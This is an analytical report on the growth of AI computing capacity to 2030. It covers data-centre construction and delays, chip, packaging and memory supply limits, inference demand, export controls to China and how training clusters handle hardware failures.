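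These waits overlap because experienced companies order transformers long before they pour a foundation, so the largest projects finish much sooner than one would expect from the longest waits. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years.

The 122 days xAI took to build Colossus 1 are a poor guide to how long a gigawatt site takes, because the company was fitting out an existing warehouse and the site had about 139 MW of IT power in September 2024. xAI projected that its successor, Colossus 2, would reach 1 GW in 12 months. Epoch AI's first entry for Colossus 2 dates from the end of February 2025. The site had 946 MW of IT power by mid-June 2026, so it passed 1 GW of facility power less than 16 months after that entry.

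### The largest sites

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for IT power doubled only every ten months. Annual growth in the two records differs by a factor of about 1.4, in line with yearly gains in chips' computation per watt.

Both trends rest on little data. The compute trend uses ten record-setting events, and randomly varying them within their margins of error gave growth rates between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year. The power trend uses only six events, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana broke its own record. The same kind of test gave growth rates between 1.5- and 2.9-fold a year for power.

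The compute trend has held since June. At the end of November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power. Extending the June trend to that date gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

The outlook for 2028 is less clear. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend as sites in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Louisiana opened with 3.5 and 3.7 million H100-equivalents. In September, it expected three sites to set power records in 2028, but at 1.7 to 2.3 GW each, they would have only about half the power implied by the trend. A line through the projected records rises 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for past records. If chips' computing capacity per watt kept improving 1.4-fold a year, total capacity at the largest site would then grow about 2.1-fold a year.

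Epoch AI calls this at most weak evidence of a slowdown. Its database may also miss future records, because it includes a planned site only once construction has started. Colossus 2 reached 1 GW in under 16 months, so a site started in early 2027 could set a record in 2028 without being in the database today.

Site size also doesn't limit training runs at present. Colossus 2 has about six times the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. At the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year from more and faster chips, training runs would take about two years to outgrow it. Linking several sites would allow even larger runs.

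### Construction starts and announced projects

In the United States, developers started construction on about 5 GW of data centres in the second quarter of 2025 and a record 11.7 GW in the same quarter of 2026. Starts fell 28% to 8.4 GW the next quarter, as the number of buildings dropped from 96 to 65 while their average size stayed about the same. In October, developers started 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record, with more than a third in three projects in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas. Cleanview considers it too early to call the third-quarter decline a trend. A monthly figure can change a lot when one campus starts a few weeks earlier or later, because a few projects make up so much of the total.

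The capacity already under construction matters more for the next two years. Cleanview counts 58 GW, in addition to the 65 GW that American data centres now have in operation. The total of 123 GW exceeds the roughly 90 GW that the 2024 study of scaling to 2030 projected for the end of the decade. Cleanview may count capacity more broadly, and some of the sites under construction will open late or never, but the study's power estimate now looks low.

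Other trackers disagree, partly because they count different things. The property firm CBRE found that capacity under construction in North America fell nearly 6% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026). It fell 29% in Northern Virginia, the largest market, which fits a shift away from established hubs where power has run short. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports 23 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025.

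The construction record looks much worse when compared with announcements. RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn by their developers or held up by local authorities in 2026. In October, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein judged only about 35% of the American pipeline credible. Both figures appear in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes another count in which only 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity was under active development.

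These low percentages are compatible with record construction because a third of the 241 GW total is still about 80 GW. Announcing a project costs little. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026. Satellite images show no work on the site, and the developer's website contains little more than a contact button. When a project like this disappears from a database, the world loses no usable computing capacity.

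### Where "half of data centres are late" came from

The most widely repeated figure on delays comes from a single firm, Sightline Climate, which predicted that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due to open in 2026 would not come online by December. In early 2026, the firm counted 777 data centres of more than 50 MW that developers had announced worldwide since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, had opening dates in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The firm based its prediction on this gap and on a typical build time of 12 to 18 months.

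Even with delays, the forecast implied that more capacity would open in 2026 than in 2025. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 GW slipped, 2026 would add 8 GW, and if 30% slipped, it would add about 11 GW. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang told Axios that 2026 was on course to beat the record set in 2025.

Other outlets changed the forecast as they repeated it. On 1 April, Bloomberg applied it to the United States, using 12 GW due in 2026 and the same 5 GW under construction. TechSpot (2026) then wrote that American projects would be "delayed or canceled", although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. In late July, Patrizio reported the forecast as a recent outlook from Currence, which is the new name of CTVC's parent company, Sightline Climate (CTVC, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*). The figures of 777 projects,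 16 GW and 5 GW were unchanged, although builders had had five more months to start work.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also dispute the underlying count. In their data, the two largest builders alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Their forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1% over six months, and their forecast for rented space changed by less than 5%. Their data is private, and they have a product to sell.

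Separate evidence shows that many projects run late. The property firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) reports that over half of projects faced delays in 2025, but doesn't give the length of the delays. Sightline found that 26% of the capacity due that year was late. These figures don't establish whether the leading labs' sites run late.

### Are the leading labs' sites late?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. Comparing those dates with its later measurements directly tests the forecasts. The table converts IT power to facility power using Epoch AI's usual multipliers of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

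| Site and main user | Forecast date for 1 GW | What happened by the end of November 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW by late March | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI and others) | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between April and mid-June | 2–4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (OpenAI, Microsoft) | March 2026 | About 760 MW | At least 8 months |
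| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | About 810 MW | At least 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Passed 1 GW between late May and early November | 0–4 months |

The Atlanta result may be a measurement error. Epoch AI had called the site a borderline case, and it already has slightly more computing capacity than Epoch AI projected for it in June. Prometheus is clearly behind, with 770,000 H100-equivalents against the million Epoch AI expected by October. Plans for later sites have also changed. Epoch AI expected Microsoft to complete the Wisconsin site in September 2027, but it is now due in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

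The leading labs' sites run late, typically by a few months. On a trend of 3.3-fold growth a year, a four-month delay would make the largest site about a third smaller on any given date. But the trend is based on the dates when sites actually opened, so subtracting the usual delay from a forecast that uses it would count the delay twice.

Delays seem to affect the leading labs less than others. Wang found that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. The largest cloud companies hold land in several places and order equipment before they settle the details of a building. If a weaker developer drops out, the next company in the queue takes its transformers. Some contracts also let a lab withdraw if its supplier is late. Anthropic, for example, can do so if Nscale misses its deadlines for the 720 MW campus it is building for Anthropic in West Virginia. That protects the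 lab's money, but the lab would still have to find the capacity elsewhere.

Delays at smaller suppliers can still affect the labs. Two former cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher, have slightly extended their delivery schedules on projects for Anthropic, partly because Anthropic and its partner changed the designs. Nebius said in November that some capacity it rents from others would arrive in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026, according to CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026).

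### Project Jupiter

The clearest case of a long delay at a leading lab's site is Project Jupiter in New Mexico. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. Stack Infrastructure is building the 1,400-acre campus, and Oracle will rent it and supply computing to OpenAI. The project could cost up to $165 billion. Epoch AI projects that it will have 1,750 MW of IT power, which would make it one of the three largest planned sites.

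The developer planned to power the campus with two private gas plants. It applied for a separate permit for each, asking for limits just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The developer had not secured all its turbines, and one application described the mix of turbine models as "depending on availability for purchase". In April 2026 it withdrew both applications and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

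Fuel cells still need gas, and the state's land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators opened a full review of the route in May. The pipeline's opening date has moved from August 2026 to February 2027, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026). The state's Supreme Court also paused two of the project's permit proceedings in August and let them resume in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*.

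That month Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice so that it could delay payments if the site missed its 2028 opening. Force majeure provisions excuse a party from some contractual obligations when events outside its control interfere. Oracle is keeping its lease and has told Reuters that the project remains on schedule, so the notice alone is weak evidence of a delay. Oracle's earlier dates are better evidence, because in June it was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated the same month that power would not arrive until 2029. OpenAI will get a very large site one to two years late, depending on which date proves right.

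Abilene, another Stargate site, grew from 211 MW of IT power in December 2025 to 824 MW in November 2026. OpenAI's overall capacity therefore depends less on any one site than the troubles at Jupiter suggest, but a lab that had planned to train at a single campus in 2027 would have had to change its plans.

### Local opposition and state pauses

Local residents objected to Project Jupiter's water use, power plant and emissions, and such opposition is now widespread. About 70% of Americans oppose building data centres in their community, according to a Gallup poll cited in Current Climate's *Data Center Silver Lining* (2026). The Financial Times found that more than 1,000 American communities had tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions in 2026.

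Until the autumn there was good reason to think these measures hardly mattered. Knuhtsen and colleagues pointed out in June that the four Indiana counties with bans had no data centres, and that Maine, whose governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Developers facing opposition often withdraw before a vote and apply again somewhere with less opposition.

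The November 2026 elections weakened that case by making it harder to move elsewhere. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centres, and Cleanview calculates that those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

Most of the promises concern projects that have not started construction, so the 58 GW under way is largely safe. Core Scientific, which builds data centres for the cloud company CoreWeave, told investors after the vote that it expected no effect on its current deliveries, according to Benzinga's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But opposition can also delay a finished site by stopping work on the surrounding grid. In Melbourne, a network company suspended part of the upgrade for a NextDC data centre because of community objections, and the site's next power increase will now come in 2028, according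 to The Straits Times' *Australian AI data centre operator NextDC shares shed 44% on revenue delay*.

Cleanview's figures give a rough upper limit on the effect of the state pauses. Developers started 38 GW in the past 12 months, up from 19 GW in the 12 months before. If all nine states stopped every new project, none of the projects moved elsewhere, and starts were spread across the states in proportion to planned capacity, the yearly total would fall by 41% to about 22 GW, still slightly more than the previous year's. Developers who expected a pause had a reason to begin before the vote, so October's high figure may include projects that would otherwise have started in the winter. Since data centres that open today reflect decisions from about two years ago, any shortfall would appear mainly in the capacity that opens from 2028 onwards.

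## Supply records: chips, packaging and memory

A finished data centre still needs chips, and far fewer firms can supply those than can supply land or electricity. Most of these suppliers report their sales every quarter, so outsiders can estimate how much new compute reaches the market and which component is limiting growth.

### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it hold the model's parameters and feed them to the logic die fast enough to keep it working. The logic die and the memory sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, calls its version of this advanced packaging CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

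Leading-edge chipmaking works close to the scale of single atoms. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), designers such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon therefore send their blueprints to TSMC instead of trying to copy its know-how. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM. For their finest circuits, TSMC and the memory makers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Edelman and Ho estimate that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. A competitor starting today would therefore add little before 2031.

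AI already uses nearly all of the world's supply of some parts but little of others. The supply shares in the table are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips. The spending shares come from a separate Epoch AI analysis.

| Part | Main makers | Share of the four designers' spending on parts, late 2025 | Share of world supply the four designers used in 2025 |
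|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 63% | Over 90% |
| Packaging | TSMC | 15% | Over 90% |
| Logic dies | TSMC | 13% | About 12% |

AI chip designers can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and PC makers. They already buy nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging, so their supply of those can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity.

### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

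Nvidia reports its revenue from AI processors but not how many it sells. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting that revenue among chip models, based on what executives say on earnings calls, and dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of Blackwells at $37,000 each, that would be about 270,000 chips, or 675,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 per chip.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide a check on this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors partly cancel, so the model's total is too low by about 0.85 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of all the AI computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Since the model undercounts the newer chips,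 real growth may have been slightly faster than estimated.

The counts for Google and Amazon are less reliable. Google's TPU chips pass through the chip designer Broadcom, so analysts estimate Google's share of Broadcom's revenue and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows how much such assumptions matter. A revision in January 2026 raised the estimated compute of all TPUs by 36%, and in March a disclosure from Amazon cut the estimated number of its Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Most estimates for a single type of chip have a 90% interval that spans a factor of two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

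Sales records also can't show whether a chip is running, because they include delivered chips that are still waiting in a warehouse for power. Suppliers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were in operation. With the stock tripling in a year, that gap corresponds to an average delay of about ten weeks, which is short enough to be ordinary installation time. But some chips may have waited much longer. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia alone held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably for customers in China.

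The records also don't show who uses the chips. Five cloud companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use from companies like these.

### 2.5-fold growth a year

The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet booked any revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to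 Epoch AI.

Supply is therefore growing much more slowly than the training compute of the largest models, which has risen four- to fivefold a year. If training compute still grew 4.2-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer, while the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to grow 1.6-fold a year, from 2.5% in 2025 to more than a quarter by 2030. That is about the share allowed for in the 2024 study of scaling to 2030. The old trend is still physically possible, but only if one company devotes that much of the world's supply to a single model.

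The speed of a leading chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so the 2.5-fold growth also requires the number of chips sold to rise about 1.6-fold a year. Part of the gain in speed came from using less precise numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower, so this source of speed is running out.

### Packaging and logic at TSMC

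Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and by the end of 2025 the designers were using 80–85% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below are analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI, with growth calculated from the midpoint of each range.

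| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (estimate) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

If packaging capacity grows only 1.4-fold, the total computing power of new chips can grow 2.5-fold only if each packaging wafer carries about 1.8 times as much computing power. That is a large increase for one chip generation. However, other firms can take some of the work. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, that TSMC's packaging and its most advanced chip production were both still tight, and that orders were moving to other chip factories and to assembly and testing firms. TSMC's capacity therefore understates the total.

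Logic has been easier to get because AI uses only a small share of the supply. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, world output of the most advanced logic wafers (the 3- and 5-nanometre generations) grew about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, but only 1.3-fold from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. If AI's use of these wafers doubled every year from its 12% share, it would reach half of the total in three to five years, depending on which rate of output growth continued.

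The limit could arrive sooner because Rubin will move to the 3-nanometre process, which accounted for only about 40% of those wafers at the end of 2025. Nvidia will then compete directly with the makers of the newest phones for manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

### The memory shortage

Memory replaced packaging as the tightest constraint in 2025. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer, and the same three companies dominate both. A wafer yields fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. Makers stack the memory dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and these wires and the circuits for a very wide data connection take up area that could have held memory cells. Stacking also raises waste, because one faulty die or joint can ruin a whole stack. If a bit of HBM needs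 three times the wafer area, for example, every extra gigabyte of HBM displaces three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

AI buyers have therefore pushed up prices for everyone else. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory chips cost ten times as much in late 2026 as a year earlier. A defence supplier in Arizona learned that servers it had ordered months before had gone to a "more important order". The richest buyers feel the shortage last, so it affects frontier labs less than price rises in consumer electronics suggest.

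Even so, the labs can buy only as much memory as suppliers can make. Counterpoint Research expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. Hindustan Times reports that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029 and that its chief financial officer expects supply to fall short through 2030. Micron has sold at least $150 billion of output in advance. Suppliers used to rely on handshake deals but now sign contracts of up to five years, and customers pay 25–30% of the price up front or help pay for factories.

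Offering more money doesn't seem to speed up supply much. According to an investor's account of a conversation with Elon Musk, Musk offered Samsung a long-term commitment and then financing guarantees for new factories. Both times, Samsung's chairman replied that everyone else was offering the same. New factories won't open until 2028.

AI chips haven't become less dependent on memory. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, and the H200, which runs at the same speed, has 141 GB. Nvidia's two main Blackwell models have roughly 75 and 115 GB per H100-equivalent. If the ratio stays within this range, HBM output has to grow about as fast as compute. Two more years of 2.5-fold growth would require about six times as much HBM from DRAM factories whose total capacity grows 1.5-fold over the same period. For that to fit, HBM would have to start at less than a quarter of DRAM capacity, and by the end it could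 take nearly all of it, leaving little for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

In a less extreme shift, HBM would double its share of DRAM capacity by 2028, so its output would triple, growing 1.7-fold a year. Denser memory, or chips that need less of it, would allow compute to grow somewhat faster. On these assumptions, sales of new compute would grow roughly 1.7- to 2-fold a year until the new factories open, down from 2.5-fold recently.

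Despite this limit, new installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, while the value of the HBM market grew only 1.9-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion. One reason was that China stopped buying HBM. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export controls took effect. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025. The four American designers now buy nearly all of it, so they can't increase their share that much again.

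Memory shortages have often turned into gluts, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of overcapacity this time too. Long contracts make a sudden glut less likely, since customers have already paid for part of the makers' output. A glut in the next two years would probably mean that AI companies had cut their orders, in which case demand for compute would be the limit on scaling.

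### Serving users and training models

Labs use the same chips to train models and to answer users' requests, so fast growth in usage can slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many requests the world's chips could handle. It assumes that every Blackwell sold by the end of 2025 runs Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

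Chips answer a request in two stages. They first process the whole prompt at once, at a rate limited by their arithmetic speed. They then write the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to read all of the model's parameters, about 500 GB, from HBM, along with stored data about the conversation so far, so memory speed limits this stage. One read of the parameters can serve many users at once, so a rack of 72 chips handles more tokens per second as users are added, up to about 870 users for prompts of 8,000 tokens. Beyond that, arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Longer prompts increase the work in both stages.

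The researchers fitted this model to 111 test runs. The chips reached about 65% of their listed arithmetic speed but only 30% of their listed memory speed. Estimated world capacity was 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Prompts of 25,000 tokens are typical of coding agents.

Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, but the available measures of demand have grown about tenfold. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, and one estimate puts all providers together at about 5 billion. Most of these are input tokens, which take less compute to process than output tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need an estimated 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. If demand for large models started in that range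 and grew tenfold a year, it would overtake capacity for 25,000-token prompts between spring 2026 and early 2029.

That range is too wide to tell when a shortage would begin. The tenfold growth rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models. If small models produce most of the growth, demand for the large ones is rising more slowly. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the largest models would become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly. Anthropic has already cut usage limits at peak hours.

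Newer chips are relieving some of the pressure. Epoch AI's index of inference performance shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more than arithmetic speed for agents' long prompts. With this extra capacity, a lab with steady usage could move chips from serving users to research.

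Usage is not steady, though. If demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, a lab that used half its compute for inference would need all of it for inference within a year. Labs would raise prices, limit usage or switch users to smaller models long before that, but inference would still compete strongly for chips.

OpenAI split its compute evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the R&D share had fallen from two-thirds to a half, for instance, fourfold growth in OpenAI's total compute would have meant only threefold growth in its R&D compute. This shift doesn't show up in chip sales, because the same chip can train a model one week and serve users the next. Forecasts that use total compute to measure research compute will be too high when inference is growing faster than R&D.

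### Export controls and Chinese labs

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market, which the US government later banned too. One of them, the H20, cost about $12,000 but had only 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, according to Epoch AI's chip tables. Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 for each H100-equivalent, roughly three times what other customers paid.

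Smuggling has made up part of the loss. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute. That puts the total at around 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone had. Trade statistics support part of this estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 H100s at typical server prices, about a seventh of the median estimate.

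China's own production can't yet fill the gap, and memory is again the main reason. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese HBM factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei made about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, probably because it could still draw on memory bought before the controls.

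Huawei can't easily close the gap in speed either, because the controls also cover EUV machines, which keeps its chips on older 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes. The company plans to compensate by stacking logic circuits vertically, but the first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as at Colossus 2. The software for Huawei's chips is also buggier and more poorly documented, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips for the next few years whenever they can get them.

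The controls have probably done little to slow the largest American training runs, and may have helped them by freeing HBM that China would have bought. American policy matters more to Chinese labs than domestic production does. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would more than double the country's compute.

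Making three million H200s for export would also take memory from other buyers. Those chips contain as much HBM as about 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B300s, which would provide roughly 3.7 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters have to show that their sales won't reduce the capacity available to American customers. That is easier to show for the 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had in stock than for chips TSMC has yet to package.

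## Training logs: keeping a very large cluster running

A lab that has bought 100,000 chips still has to keep them working together on one model, day and night, for weeks or months. How well it does this largely determines the share of peak speed the chips achieve, which is the last term in the calculation of training compute. A few companies have published logs of large training runs, which show how often machines break and how much time is lost to each failure.

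### Why one broken chip can stop a run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips split a batch of text, and each calculates how the model's parameters should change to predict its portion better. The chips add up these proposed changes, known as gradients, update the parameters and start the next step. This is called synchronous training because every chip needs the total before it can continue. If one chip drops out, its gradients never arrive and the whole cluster waits. The software that exchanges gradients usually works with a fixed list of chips, so operators have to replace the faulty machine and restart all the others.

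The cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters, the training algorithm's running records and its position in the training data. After a failure, all the chips load the latest checkpoint and redo the work done since it was saved.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, each server stopped the run about once every 14 months on average, but 4,000 servers together stopped it about every 2.6 hours. Doubling the number of servers halves the time between interruptions. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen et al., 2026) cites measurements that confirm this relation for jobs on more than 32 GPUs.

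Hardware caused 78% of Meta's interruptions. High-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, was the largest cause, at 23%. Faults in the GPUs' arithmetic units used to be the leading cause, but Meta cut them to 7% by fixing specific defects and quickly removing faulty GPUs.

Failure rates therefore depend partly on maintenance. Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. The rate in the later job was about 40% lower. Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers, or 4.9 a day per 1,000.

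Meta's 32,000-GPU job made progress 95–97% of the time despite nine interruptions a day. It lost 43 to 72 minutes a day, or only about five to eight minutes per interruption.

### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint can pause training, so a lab has to decide how often to do it. Suppose each save takes a time C, the lab saves every T minutes, and failures come M minutes apart on average. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves, which costs another T/2 minutes of repeated work every M minutes, or a share T/(2M). The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

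T = √(2 × C × M)

This is the Young–Daly formula. At that interval, the total loss is √(2C/M). The table applies it to Meta's failure rate.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best interval, one-minute saves | Time lost, one-minute saves | Time lost, five-second saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 18 minutes | 11% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 20% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 63% | 18% |

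The formula assumes that the interval between saves is much shorter than the time between failures. That is not true at a million GPUs with one-minute saves, so the 63% in the last row is not a real prediction.

Assuming one-minute pauses is also pessimistic, since Meta lost less than half of the 11% in the first row. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a system that saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9% (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). Saving this quickly removes most of the loss that the formula describes.

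It does not shorten the time needed to restart, which the formula leaves out. Meta's restarts took up to 10 minutes at 98,000 GPUs. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on a 16,000-GPU cluster but about 200 seconds at 98,000. Finding a replacement GPU could take five minutes unless the lab kept spares ready, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

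Lee and colleagues use an extended formula that includes restart time. With one-minute saves and 10-minute restarts, it predicts that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend 69% of its time on useful work, and a cluster of a million would spend 23%. These figures may be too high, because the team expects restarts to take longer as clusters grow. A cluster of more than 600,000 GPUs with a failure every five minutes might need over an hour for each restart, and would then spend more than 90% of its time restarting.

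### Training through failures

Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. At the rate in their 32,000-GPU log, it would have one about every 50 minutes, and they don't explain the gap. New hardware could account for some of it, since hidden defects often surface early in a chip's life. If each failure stalls the whole cluster for 10 minutes, the cluster trains for 80% of the time with a failure every 50 minutes, but only 44% with one every 18 minutes, not counting the work it has to repeat.

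Their solution is to divide the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on their own part of the data. The groups exchange gradients after every step. When a GPU fails, its group drops out for repair and the others keep training. Once repaired, the group copies the current parameters from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, which puts it exactly in sync with the others.

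Meta tested this on 98,000 H100s, split into 12 groups across four buildings, with a model of several trillion parameters. Each GPU did about 450 trillion operations a second, roughly 45% of its 16-bit peak. When the researchers shut down one group, the others stalled for about three minutes, then for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. A safeguard against sudden changes in power draw and a software bug caused 90 seconds of the stalling. The team had found fixes for both but had not been able to repeat the test when it reported the results.

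Without those two problems, the total stall would be about three minutes per failure. In each 18-minute cycle, the cluster would then run at full strength for eight minutes and with 11 of its 12 groups for seven, which gives 80% effective training time. With the measured stalls, it would be about 71%.

Dropping a group leaves less data for some steps, which could harm the model. Meta checked this on only 256 GPUs, training small models on 500 billion tokens. Even when three groups at a time were missing for thousands of steps, the finished models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. The full-scale test was too short to show whether this holds for a model with trillions of parameters.

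Meta's current method would not work on a million GPUs, because a three-minute stall every five minutes would waste 60% of the time. Clusters may reach that size by 2030, since the projected run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use about two million chips even if each were as powerful as 10 H100s. At the failure rate in Meta's log, a cluster of two million chips would have a failure every two and a half minutes.

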